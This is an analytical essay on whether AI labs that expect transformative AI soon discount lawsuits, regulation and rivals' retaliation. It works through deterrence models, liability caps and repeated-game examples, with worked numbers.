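# Do AI labs that expect transformative AI soon give less weight to later accountability?

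## The question and what would count as an answer

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They answer for much of their conduct only long afterwards, in court, before regulators or under laws passed later. Some of their leaders expect AI to transform the world within a few years, which may be before a court would reach a verdict on what the labs do now. Few researchers have directly studied whether this expectation makes labs care less about penalties that come later.

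A lab that has just finished training a model might have to choose between releasing it now, after little testing, and spending three months testing it properly. If it waits, it may immediately lose customers to a rival that releases first. If it releases now and the testing misses a dangerous fault, lawsuits and legislative hearings will probably follow, but years later.

Plaintiffs say that OpenAI faced such a choice and chose speed when it released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. Theirs was the first suit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that chief executive Sam Altman moved the release forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles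 Times (2025) reported. They also allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to find the model's faults by deliberately attacking it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. In June 2026 lawyers for another plaintiff alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week, in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued four months later, and their accusations include insufficient testing, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). These are all allegations, but the dates are on record. The first of these suits came fifteen months after the release, and the attorneys general filed theirs twenty-nine months after it.

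A verdict takes even longer. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube in a case about addictive social media that had begun thirty-two months earlier, in July 2023. If the Raine case took as long, its verdict would come in about April 2028, almost four years after the release and before any appeal. Anyone who believed in May 2024 that AI would transform the world by 2027 would have expected the transformation to come before the verdict.

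### The hypothesis

Holding all else equal, a lab that expects transformative AI sooner gives less weight to penalties that arrive later.

The weight a lab gives a penalty is how much it would give up today to avoid it. Suppose two labs have the same rivals, finances, lawyers and values, and each expects to pay a $100 million court judgment in five years. One expects transformative AI in three years and the other in thirty. If the hypothesis is true, the first lab would pay less today to avoid the judgment. How much less depends on when it expects transformative AI and how much the judgment would still matter to it afterward. The two labs would pay almost the same to avoid a fine due next week.

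Evidence for the hypothesis would be a lab giving less weight to a penalty the longer it is delayed. A lab that cares little about any penalty, early or late, may be reckless, rich or badly run, but its behaviour does not support the hypothesis. Social scientists know similar patterns from other settings, such as officials in their last term. The general term used here is "horizon effect", meaning a change in conduct that comes from expecting a relationship, an office or an order to end.

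The hypothesis is also narrower than the complaint that labs take risks for gain. A lab may give a future lawsuit its full weight and still release a model because it expects to earn more than the lawsuit will cost. A company that didn't expect transformative AI could make the same calculation.

### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it by its effect on the world and then gave three more concrete versions, any one of which would do:

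- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives a change of that size;
- AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human workers;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology built around AI that itself drives such a change.

Open Philanthropy later explained that most people who encountered the definition imagined a much smaller change than it describes. It compared six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

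Lab leaders speak more often of artificial general intelligence (AGI), powerful AI or superintelligence than of transformative AI. Those terms mostly describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on society. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "short timelines" to mean that a system matching the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks will arrive before the end of this decade. Courts could continue to operate after such a system exists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes a group of experts who may expect the technology soon but economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. A lab leader who held that view would have no reason to think a verdict in 2031 would not matter. The hypothesis therefore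 depends on when a leader expects money, courts and governments to change. In what follows, short timelines means the belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years.

Accountability means being made to answer for conduct afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist. The actor must explain its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, stress standards and sanctions, and count investors and consumers among those who can impose them. Their wider definition suits labs better, because a customer who cancels a subscription can hurt a lab without asking it for an explanation.

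Both definitions place accountability after the fact. Grant and Keohane distinguish it from checks and balances, which require someone else's consent before an action can happen. A law that forbids releasing a model until an inspector approves it is a check in this sense. It takes effect immediately, so the lab's expectations about 2030 do not weaken it.

### Who can hold a lab to account, and how soon

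| Form | Who imposes it | What the lab may lose | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and users | Journalists, customers, the wider public | Reputation, subscriptions | Days to weeks |
| Staff | Employees who object, speak out or resign | Skilled people, trust inside the company | Weeks to months |
| Investors | Shareholders and lenders | Access to capital, or cheap capital | Days if the company is listed; otherwise months, until it next needs money |
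| Regulators | Government agencies | Fines, freedom to operate | Months to years |
| Civil suits | Courts, when injured people or attorneys general sue | Damages, freedom to operate | One to two years until the suit, two to three more until a verdict |
| Elections and legislation | Voters and the legislators they choose | Favourable law, political support | Two years to a decade |

The forms of accountability are adapted from lists by Grant and Keohane and by Bovens to fit a private company. The delays are rough estimates, since neither work gives any. The figure for civil suits is based on the cases above and on Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's founding agreement, which took twenty-one months from filing in federal court to a verdict. Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations. Delay can therefore remove a legal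 penalty altogether, whatever a lab believes about AI.

A single penalty can also have early and late parts. A lawsuit makes news the day it is filed, and investors may react within the week, but damages come only after the verdict. A lab with short timelines could take the publicity very seriously while giving almost no weight to the damages. Looking only at whether a lab "cares about lawsuits" would miss this difference.

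Elections are the most indirect form of accountability. Voters cannot remove a lab's chief executive, but they can elect legislators who create new duties or liability. Bovens counts voters and elected representatives among the forums of political accountability for a similar reason, though with public bodies in mind. Elections are also the slowest route in the table, so a horizon effect should be largest there.

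### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about short timelines often treat three claims as one, though each can be true while the next is false. The claims are that lab leaders believe transformative AI is near, that this belief makes them give less weight to later penalties, and that giving those penalties less weight changes what their labs do.

Public statements are weak evidence of what a lab's leaders believe about timelines. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting predictions often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, and that talk of AGI as both imminent and inevitable helps its promoters avoid short-term accountability. If so, a lab could benefit from predicting that AGI will arrive soon even if it didn't believe this. Legislators might delay regulation and investors might provide more money because they believed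 the prediction. The lab would then face fewer penalties and worry less about them, which would look much like a horizon effect but would result from other people's beliefs. Better evidence of what leaders expect would be hard to fake, such as debts and contracts that pay off only if AI advances quickly, forecasts in internal documents, testimony under oath, or the same predicted date given to audiences with opposite interests.

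How much weight a lab gives to later accountability is the hardest part of the question to observe, because the weighing happens in private. The closest published statement of the worry is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi and colleagues argue that once people treat AGI as destiny, it becomes a more urgent question than corporate accountability. They add that the prospect of superintelligence has no near-term financial consequences for the companies, because profits are safe if AI stays controllable and irrelevant if it doesn't and humans go extinct. This is a reason a lab might discount a late penalty, but it does not show that any lab has, and Loi and colleagues are mainly concerned with the priorities of public debate.

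Direct evidence would be a memo or message in which a decision-maker disregards a penalty because it would come late. Without such evidence, one can compare what labs spend to avoid early and late penalties. If a lab expects transformative AI in 2028 but spends heavily in 2026 to defeat a liability law whose first verdicts would come in 2031, it appears to give those verdicts some weight. But the law might also scare investors within a month, and the lab could be spending to prevent that.

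Giving less weight to later accountability may not change what a lab does. Penalties that arrive within weeks may be enough to keep its testing thorough. The person who gives later accountability less weight may also not be the one who decides. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where many people handle a policy before anyone carries it out. The same is true of labs. A chief executive may expect AI to transform the world in two years, while the lab's general counsel, board and insurers plan for ten years without such a change.

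Short timelines can also push towards more caution. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 405*, wrote that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Clark divided possible responses into "no regret" actions, which are useful whatever the date, and "regretful" ones, which have significant downsides if the date turns out to be wrong. The regretful list includes much stricter security inside labs and mandatory third-party testing before release. Clark wrote as an individual and did not commit Anthropic to any of it. The belief that might lead a lab to give little weight to a verdict in 2031 also gives Clark a reason to want tests before the next release, so nobody can infer a lab's conduct from its timeline alone.

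Testing the conduct claim requires comparing a lab with itself before and after its leaders' timelines shortened, or comparing two labs with similar rivals and finances but different timelines. The evidence would be differences in how long labs test, when they release models and whether they keep their promises. A single example of haste is not enough. In the GPT-4o suits, the plaintiffs allege that competition was the motive, and a company that expected AGI in 2060 might have hurried for the same reason. The comparisons are also hard to make from outside. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that many labs disclose too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability after harm. Lawsuits reveal some of this information, but only years later.

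### Why it matters, and how to proceed

Accountability restrains people mostly because they expect to be sanctioned later. Grant and Keohane note that although sanctions come after an abuse of power, anticipating them may deter the powerful from committing it. If lab leaders do not expect to feel the sanction, a promise, a liability law or an election restrains them less than it appears to, and making a fine larger may help less than imposing it earlier.

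To judge whether that is so, one has to:

1. work out how far an expected date should lower the weight of a later penalty, and when it should not;
2. ask whether promises between rival labs can hold if each thinks the race may soon end;
3. look at officials, rulers and managers who expected their own term or regime to end, because their conduct has left a longer record;
4. compare the dates that lab leaders give in public with what they borrow, build and sign;
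5. follow the safety promises that labs made, withdrew and renewed between 2023 and 2026;
6. establish what labs stand to lose in court, in politics and with investors, and what they spend to protect it;
7. separate the effect of timelines from that of competition, money and politics;
8. find ways to make penalties arrive while they still count.

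## How an expected arrival date changes the weight of a later penalty

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between what people gain from an offence and the penalty they expect for it. Most start from a model in Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Becker counts tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as offences alongside robbery and murder, so the model also suits a company deciding whether to skip precautions.

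Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gains from the offence, including any satisfaction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U converts money into utility. A risk-neutral offender compares Y with p times f. Suppose a lab can earn an extra $200 million by skipping three months of testing before releasing a model, but skipping it brings a 50 per cent chance of a $1 billion court judgment. The expected penalty is $500 million, so the lab does the testing.

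This expression does not depend on when the punishment comes. Becker discounts the future only when he converts a prison sentence into a monetary cost, where later years count for less. *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* (Listokin, 2007) extends discounting to the wait before punishment. Because criminals discount the future, the same sentence deters them less the longer it takes to arrive.

### How much delay alone weakens a penalty

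A mass pardon in Italy allowed economists to estimate how much offenders discount future penalties. In the summer of 2006, Italy released more than 20,000 prisoners with less than three years left to serve, over a third of all its inmates. Those who reoffended would generally have to serve the remaining time on top of any new sentence, so two people with the same original sentence faced different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had first entered prison. In *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016) followed the released prisoners for seventeen months and measured how reoffending fell as the threatened sentence grew longer. From this they estimated an average annual discount factor of 0.74, meaning that a penalty one year further off counted for about three quarters as much.

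The estimates ranged from 0.66 for immigrants to 0.99 for the better educated. Lab executives presumably have more in common with the better educated, but the figure for that group is uncertain because only 3 per cent of the sample had completed secondary school. Companies also tend to discount at their cost of capital. The examples below use 10 per cent a year, a common rate for a risky business.

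There is less evidence than many people assume that delay itself changes behaviour. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024), Dušek and Traxler surveyed scholars of crime and found that 48 per cent thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence, while 35 per cent knew of no evidence. They then studied speeding tickets in a Czech town where a backlog had delayed some tickets by up to three months, and where they later had software process others in random order. Drivers slowed down as soon as they received a ticket and kept to the lower speed, whether the ticket had come quickly or late. But when a ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence, the share of fines paid on time fell by 7 to 9 per cent. A laboratory experiment, *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), found that deterrence did not fall steadily as delay increased.

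The speeding result is compatible with discounting over several years, because at 10 per cent a year a three-month delay reduces a penalty's weight by only about 2.5 per cent. The payment result may matter more for labs. Dušek and Traxler think drivers took a delayed ticket as a sign that the authority was bad at enforcement. A lab could draw the same conclusion from slow courts and lower its estimate of p, whatever it believed about AI.

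### Adding the arrival of transformative AI

A delayed penalty may also never be felt. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain the effect with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may eat them first. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, the bird should value the berries as though it discounted the future at the crows' arrival rate. Similarly, transformative AI may arrive before a judgment against a lab and prevent the lab from feeling the penalty. Unlike the bird, the lab would welcome this because it would avoid a loss.

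Transformative AI might leave some or all of a penalty intact. Finance has a standard way to handle this. *Defaultable Term Structure Models with Fractional Recovery of Par* (Duffie, 1998) describes models in which a borrower may default on a bond at any time. One of them, by Jarrow and Turnbull, assumes that a bond in default keeps a fixed fraction of the value of an identical bond with no risk of default. Similarly, the carry-over, κ, is the fraction of a penalty that remains after transformative AI arrives.

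Together these parts give the weight of a penalty that falls due after a delay of d years:

w(d) = e^(−rd) [e^(−λd) + (1 − e^(−λd))κ]

The first factor, e^(−rd), discounts the penalty at a yearly rate r. Inside the brackets, e^(−λd) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived when the penalty falls due, in which case the penalty applies in full. The probability that it has arrived is 1 − e^(−λd), and then only the share κ of the penalty remains. If the lab's median forecast is that transformative AI will arrive in T years, the arrival rate λ is ln 2 divided by T. The formula combines standard parts and is not a published result. The same arithmetic applies to rivals in a repeated game, who keep their promises because they fear later retaliation.

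Take a $1 billion penalty that is certain to fall due in four years. The size and delay are realistic: in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books that it had begun downloading in 2021. A lab with a median forecast of 20 years sees an 87 per cent chance that the penalty comes before transformative AI. A lab with a median of 3 years sees a 40 per cent chance. With r at 0.1, the weights are:

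| Carry-over (κ) | After transformative AI arrives, the penalty | Weight, median 20 years | Weight, median 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vanishes | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | keeps four fifths of its force | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 1 | is unchanged | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | is half as heavy again | 0.71 | 0.87 |

If the penalty vanishes when transformative AI arrives, the lab with the 20-year forecast would pay up to about $580 million today to avoid it, and the lab with the 3-year forecast only $270 million. If four fifths of the penalty's force survives, the difference shrinks to about $60 million. If the penalty grows, the lab that expects transformative AI sooner should give it more weight. Short timelines lower the weight of a later penalty only when κ is below 1, because the derivative of w with respect to λ is d·e^(−(r+λ)d)·(κ − 1), which has the same sign as κ − 1.

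In the testing example, the expected penalty was $500 million and the gain from haste was $200 million. If κ is 0 and the judgment is four years away, the lab with the 20-year forecast values the penalty at $292 million and still tests its model. The lab with the 3-year forecast values it at $133 million, less than the gain from haste, so it doesn't test. If κ is 0.8, both labs test.

The gap between the two labs also depends on the delay. With κ at 0, a fine due next week has a weight above 0.99 for both. A penalty ten years away has a weight of 0.26 with the 20-year forecast and 0.04 with the 3-year forecast. With the 3-year forecast, each further year of delay would multiply the weight by 0.72, close to the 0.74 that Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for released prisoners.

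Assuming a constant arrival rate is convenient but crude. With a median of 3 years, it implies a 21 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives in the first year and a 10 per cent chance that it still hasn't arrived after ten. A leader who says "about 2029" probably thinks both are much less likely. That leader would give almost full weight to penalties due within a year, and less weight than the formula suggests to those due in ten years. The arrival date in the formula should be when courts and money change, which may be years after capable systems appear.

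Leaders may also be unsure which rate is right. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss a model by Peter Sozou in which the rate is constant but unknown, and the decision-maker lowers their estimate of it the longer nothing happens. A lab that gives equal chances to a 3-year and a 20-year median should see a 40 per cent chance that a judgment ten years off comes before transformative AI, against 26 per cent if it used the average of the two rates. After three uneventful years, it should lower the probability of the faster rate from 50 to 36 per cent. If κ is below 1, its concern about distant penalties should then recover, and outsiders could look for this change when a lab's predicted dates slip.

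### How much of a penalty would survive

Nobody can measure κ in advance. It also differs between penalties, because transformative AI could affect a fine, a prison term and a ruined reputation in different ways.

One reason a later penalty might carry little weight is that AI could change the economy before the courts rule. Courts work slowly, so if that change comes within a few years, a case filed beforehand may concern a company and a market that no longer exist. A government that relies on a lab's systems for its defence or tax revenue may prefer to shield the lab from claims. In the extreme case, whoever controls the most capable AI could ignore a judgment.

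Money might also matter much less, because a billion dollars would buy little of importance if AI made most goods nearly free or a small group decided who got them. Even without such an upheaval, a fine can lose force as a company grows. A $1 billion fine would take a third of the value of a $3 billion company but a thousandth of the value of a $1 trillion company. A lab that expects to grow that much can expect a fine fixed in today's dollars to hurt less, even if the courts still enforce it.

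If transformative AI makes money meaningless, later fines won't matter to a lab, but neither will later profits, so it has less reason to hurry for them. If courts lose their power while wealth keeps its value, the lab can keep the profits and escape the penalty. A lab leader who dismisses future fines because money won't matter, yet works hard for a larger share of future profits, is inconsistent.

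The main argument for a high κ is that institutions often survive great economic changes. The definition of transformative AI compares it with the industrial revolution, and British courts went on enforcing debts and contracts throughout that period. Parliament added new penalties as factories spread, and in 1833 it created inspectors to enforce limits on child labour. After transformative AI arrives, the people with the most influence would probably include shareholders and officials whose wealth and authority rest on existing law. They would have good reasons to keep that law, and AI systems trained to obey it might help them. However, developers cannot yet make AI follow the law reliably, and technological upheavals have sometimes allowed a new elite to displace an old one.

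Some penalties could become heavier. AI could search millions of internal messages and reconstruct who knew what before a release, so a claim that would fail today for lack of proof might succeed in 2031. A richer defendant can pay damages that it couldn't pay now, and courts may set punitive damages partly by a defendant's wealth. Legislators may also impose liability for past conduct. The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were legal at the time, but courts have held that the 1980 Superfund law imposed civil liability for toxic waste that companies had dumped years earlier.

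κ may be higher for executives than for the company. An executive who expects their shares to be worth much more in a richer world would lose more by forfeiting them. A prison sentence would also be a greater loss if life outside had become longer and better.

A leader who is unsure has to average over these possibilities. Suppose the leader sees a 20 per cent chance that transformative AI cancels a penalty, a 60 per cent chance that it leaves the penalty unchanged and a 20 per cent chance that it doubles it. The average κ is then 1, so the arrival date makes no difference to the weight, despite the chance that the penalty vanishes. κ would be near 0 for every penalty only if courts, voters and property all stopped mattering, and transformative AI could arrive without any of that happening. For a fixed fine on a fast-growing lab, though, a κ well below 1 is easy to defend.

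### Extinction

Human extinction should not be counted as another case in which κ is 0. It would cancel every penalty, but it would also kill the offender, so a lab leader would not be better off for escaping judgment this way, as they would be if the courts had lost their power.

The effect of extinction risk on a leader's decision depends on whether the leader thinks the lab can change that risk. A leader who believes that rivals would create the same danger anyway may treat it as outside the lab's control. The risk then lowers the weight of everything that comes later, including profits, and favours immediate benefits. If the lab's own haste adds to the danger, the added risk is a reason to slow down. For example, if skipping the tests raises the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, a leader with a $10 billion stake in the lab loses $10 million in expectation, before counting any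 lives. Such a leader could stop worrying about courts and still become more careful.

### Discounting, outweighing and capped loss

A lab may accept a large future penalty because the gain outweighs it, even without any discounting for AI. In the testing example, the lab with a 3-year forecast and κ at 0 discounted an expected penalty of $500 million to $133 million, and so accepted it for a gain of $200 million. If the gain were $600 million, the lab would skip the tests even if the judgment were due tomorrow and it gave the $500 million full weight.

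Short timelines can also make the gain from an action outweigh a later penalty. A lab that believes the first company to build transformative AI will dominate the economy may value a three-month lead at $600 million, where a lab with a longer forecast would value it at $200 million. The belief changes the lab's conduct by raising the gain it expects, while the weight it gives the penalty stays the same.

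Loss is capped because a company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call defendants "judgment proof" when they cannot pay what they owe in full. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it will never have to pay that much. It may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

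Suppose a lab has $3 billion in assets and its next model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Testing costs $160 million and halves that chance. Testing is worthwhile for society because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. Strict liability makes the lab pay for any harm it causes, but the lab can lose only $3 billion. Testing therefore reduces the lab's expected loss by $150 million, which is less than testing costs, so the lab does not test.

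Under a negligence rule, the same lab would test. Shavell points out that a defendant who takes proper care is not liable under such a rule, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If proper care means testing, the lab can spend $160 million to avoid an expected loss of $300 million (a 10 per cent chance of losing $3 billion). Negligence rules can therefore induce care even from some companies that could not pay for all the harm they might do, though not from those with very few assets.

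Companies in this position also have less reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought coverage for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear.

A cap on liability matters to AI labs mainly in catastrophes, because an ordinary lawsuit against a large lab is unlikely to reach it. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but did not limit the harm an accident could cause. When a cap does apply, it affects a lab equally whether the lab expects transformative AI in 2028 or 2060.

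### Gambling for resurrection

A company close to failure may not only ignore losses it cannot pay but also seek out risk. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, explains that shareholders of a company near bankruptcy keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and leave the losses to creditors if it fails.

If a company with $1 billion in assets and $1.5 billion in debts plays safe, its shareholders get nothing. If it instead stakes everything on a project with a 20 per cent chance of turning the assets into $3 billion and an 80 per cent chance of losing them all, the expected value of the assets falls to $600 million, but the shareholders' expected share rises to $300 million. *Walking Wounded or Living Dead?* (Bruche and Llobet, 2011) argues that insolvent banks have a similar incentive to extend bad loans, which hides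 their losses while they hope for a recovery.

A lab that will run out of money unless it makes a breakthrough soon could reason the same way. Its disregard for lawsuits would look like a horizon effect but would result from its finances. The Mercatus Center also warns of managers who expect bankruptcy soon and run the company for their own benefit in the meantime. That is a true horizon effect, though the event they expect is bankruptcy rather than transformative AI.

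But companies in trouble do not always gamble. In *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019), Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz question what they call a prevalent view among banking researchers, that distressed banks gamble. In *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), they examined US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, which both included financial crises. On average, distressed banks reduced their debt relative to their capital and cut the risks that outsiders could observe. Regulation, managers' own incentives and the value of staying in business can all keep a bank from gambling. The last applies strongly to a lab that expects enormous profits, since it would lose them if it failed.

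### Why the remedies differ

Discounting, outweighing and capped loss can all lead a lab to skip its tests, but each is affected by different changes in the penalty. The table uses the numbers from the examples above, with strict liability in the capped-loss case.

| Why the lab skips testing | Penalty comes sooner | Penalty becomes larger | Lab must insure in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting: gain of $200 million, penalty weighs $133 million | Works: at six months it weighs $424 million | Works: doubled, it weighs $266 million | Works if the lab pays the premium at once |
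| Outweighing: gain of $600 million, penalty weighs $500 million | Fails: it already has full weight | Works: a $1.5 billion judgment weighs $750 million | Fails: a fair premium is $500 million |
| Capped loss: testing costs $160 million and saves the lab $150 million | Fails: the lab still cannot pay more than it has | Fails: the lab cannot pay the existing $10 billion | Works: testing cuts the premium by $500 million |

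When a lab's possible loss is capped, insurance makes it more careful only if the insurer can check whether the lab tests its models and sets the premium accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured lab has even less reason to be careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring companies to hold minimum assets or insurance can keep those with few assets out of an activity altogether, which may be undesirable.

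Raising penalties is also a poor way to make up for long delays. With a 3-year forecast and κ at 0, a judgment ten years away would have to be 27 times as large to carry the same weight as an immediate one. A $1 billion penalty would become $27 billion, which many companies could not pay, so the cap would limit how far a larger penalty could offset the discounting.

The two can also combine at ordinary delays. For the lab with $3 billion in assets under a negligence rule, testing costs $160 million and avoids an expected loss of $300 million. If the judgment would come in four years and κ is 0, that loss counts as $175 million with a 20-year forecast, so the lab tests, but only $80 million with a 3-year forecast, so it does not.

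## Whether promises between rivals hold when the race may end soon

Rivals can also penalise a lab later. Suppose two labs promise each other to test every new model for three months before releasing it. They have no enforceable contract, so each lab's main reason to keep its word is that the other will stop testing too if it discovers a breach. Like a court judgment, this retaliation comes after the breach, and transformative AI may arrive before it affects the lab that broke its promise.

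Game theorists analyse such promises with the prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each lab chooses to run tests or skip them. The table gives one lab's payoff for each of the four outcomes, labelled with the standard letters from game theory.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Lab skips** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the labs meet only once, each does better by skipping the tests, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the other lab tests and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab skips. Both therefore skip and get 1, although both would prefer to test and get 3.

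### When keeping the promise pays

Repetition can change this. Suppose each lab tests until the other skips once, and then skips for ever. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that this is the strongest possible punishment for a breach. Let δ be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with this one. A lab that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that breaks it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if

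3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

δ depends on how much a lab discounts the future in general and how likely the race is to continue for another round. Suppose the labs check on each other once a year, each lab gives a payoff 0.9 times as much weight if it comes a year later, and the race ends when transformative AI arrives. A lab with a median forecast of three years sees a 79 per cent chance that the race lasts another year. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.79 = 0.71, so the promise can hold. With a median of one year, δ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low. The promise can hold only if the median is at least about fourteen months.

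Even above that threshold, a lab cannot be sure that its rival will keep the promise, and if it tests alone, it gets nothing in that round. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a stricter measure: how likely the rival must be to keep the promise before a lab gains by keeping it too. The table shows this measure for the two labs, assuming that a rival who breaks the promise always skips testing.

| Median forecast | δ, yearly checks | Trust needed | δ, monthly checks | Trust needed |
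|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.87 | 8% | 0.99 | under 1% |
| 3 years | 0.71 | 25% | 0.97 | 1% |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 40% | 0.96 | 2% |
| 1 year | 0.45 | promise fails | 0.94 | 4% |

Short timelines make a promise less likely to hold well before they make it impossible to sustain. With yearly checks, a lab with a 20-year forecast should keep its word even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat. A lab with a two-year forecast should do so only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the rival is honest.

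Monthly checks help because a lab that cheats profits for only one month before its rival responds. This assumes that one undetected breach can't win the whole race. Suppose a single month of skipped tests would give a lab a decisive lead. With monthly checks and a one-year forecast, the promise fails if that lead is worth more than about nine months of the profits both labs make while they test. A lab that expects the winner to dominate the economy would value the lead at far more than that.

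Whether a promise holds also depends on the payoffs. If a lab that was the only one to skip got 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.78. With yearly checks, a lab with a three-year forecast would then break its promise, while one with a 20-year forecast could still keep it.

These figures also assume that retaliation has no force after transformative AI arrives (the carry-over κ is 0). If the labs went on competing afterwards, a lab that had cheated would keep losing from retaliation every year. Even with yearly checks and a one-year forecast, the promise would hold if about 2 per cent of the force of retaliation survived. In this game, a lab with a short timeline breaks its promise only if it expects the rivalry to end almost completely.

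Labs may also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose two labs promise to test and check each other's compliance once a year, but the first expects transformative AI in ten years and the second in one. The second lab gains by cheating, and if the first knows this, it has no reason to test alone. The promise therefore fails even though only one lab has a short timeline. It also fails if the first lab only believes that the second has a short timeline, so a chief executive who publicly predicts transformative AI within a year may weaken rivals' trust even without believing the prediction.

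### When the last round is known

So far neither lab has known which round will be the last. If both knew, the promise should fail from the start. In the last round, neither lab has later retaliation to fear, so both skip. In the second-to-last round, both know they will skip in the last one whatever happens, so they skip then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

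In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten gave the example of a chain store with branches in twenty towns that faces a possible competitor in each, one town after another. The store could start a costly price war against the first competitor to frighten off the rest. But in the twentieth town nobody is left to frighten, so the store would not fight there. The competitor in that town knows this and enters, which makes fighting in the nineteenth town pointless, and so on back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but thought a sensible manager would fight the early competitors anyway.

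A promise to test can break down even though no lab leader knows exactly when transformative AI will arrive. The calculations above used a constant arrival rate, but for a leader who expects transformative AI in about 2029, the chance that it arrives within the next twelve months rises as that year approaches. With yearly checks and the original payoffs, mutual testing breaks down once that chance exceeds 44 per cent. If both labs expect to reach that point in 2029 and to skip their tests from then on, neither loses anything by skipping in 2028, and the promise unravels just as it does with a known last round. Monthly checks make this much less likely, because the chance of arrival within a single month would have to reach about 50 per cent, and hardly anyone could predict the date that precisely.

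Backward induction also requires each player to be certain that the other is purely self-interested and will follow the same reasoning. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues relaxed this assumption in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They suppose that one player sees a small chance that the other can only play "tit for tat", cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. If the other player is self-interested, cheating early would reveal this, and both would then cheat for the rest of the game. A self-interested player therefore does better by imitating tit for tat until near the end, and the opponent does better by cooperating in return.

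Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player cheats has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate for most of it. With the payoffs above and a 10 per cent chance that the rival plays tit for tat, their result rules out cheating until about 63 rounds remain, at least in the equilibria that are best for both players. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.) They note that this limit is loose, so cooperation may last much longer. If labs check on each other monthly, 63 rounds take more than five years, and the result does not guarantee cooperation between labs that expect the race to end sooner. With weekly checks, 63 rounds take about fourteen months.

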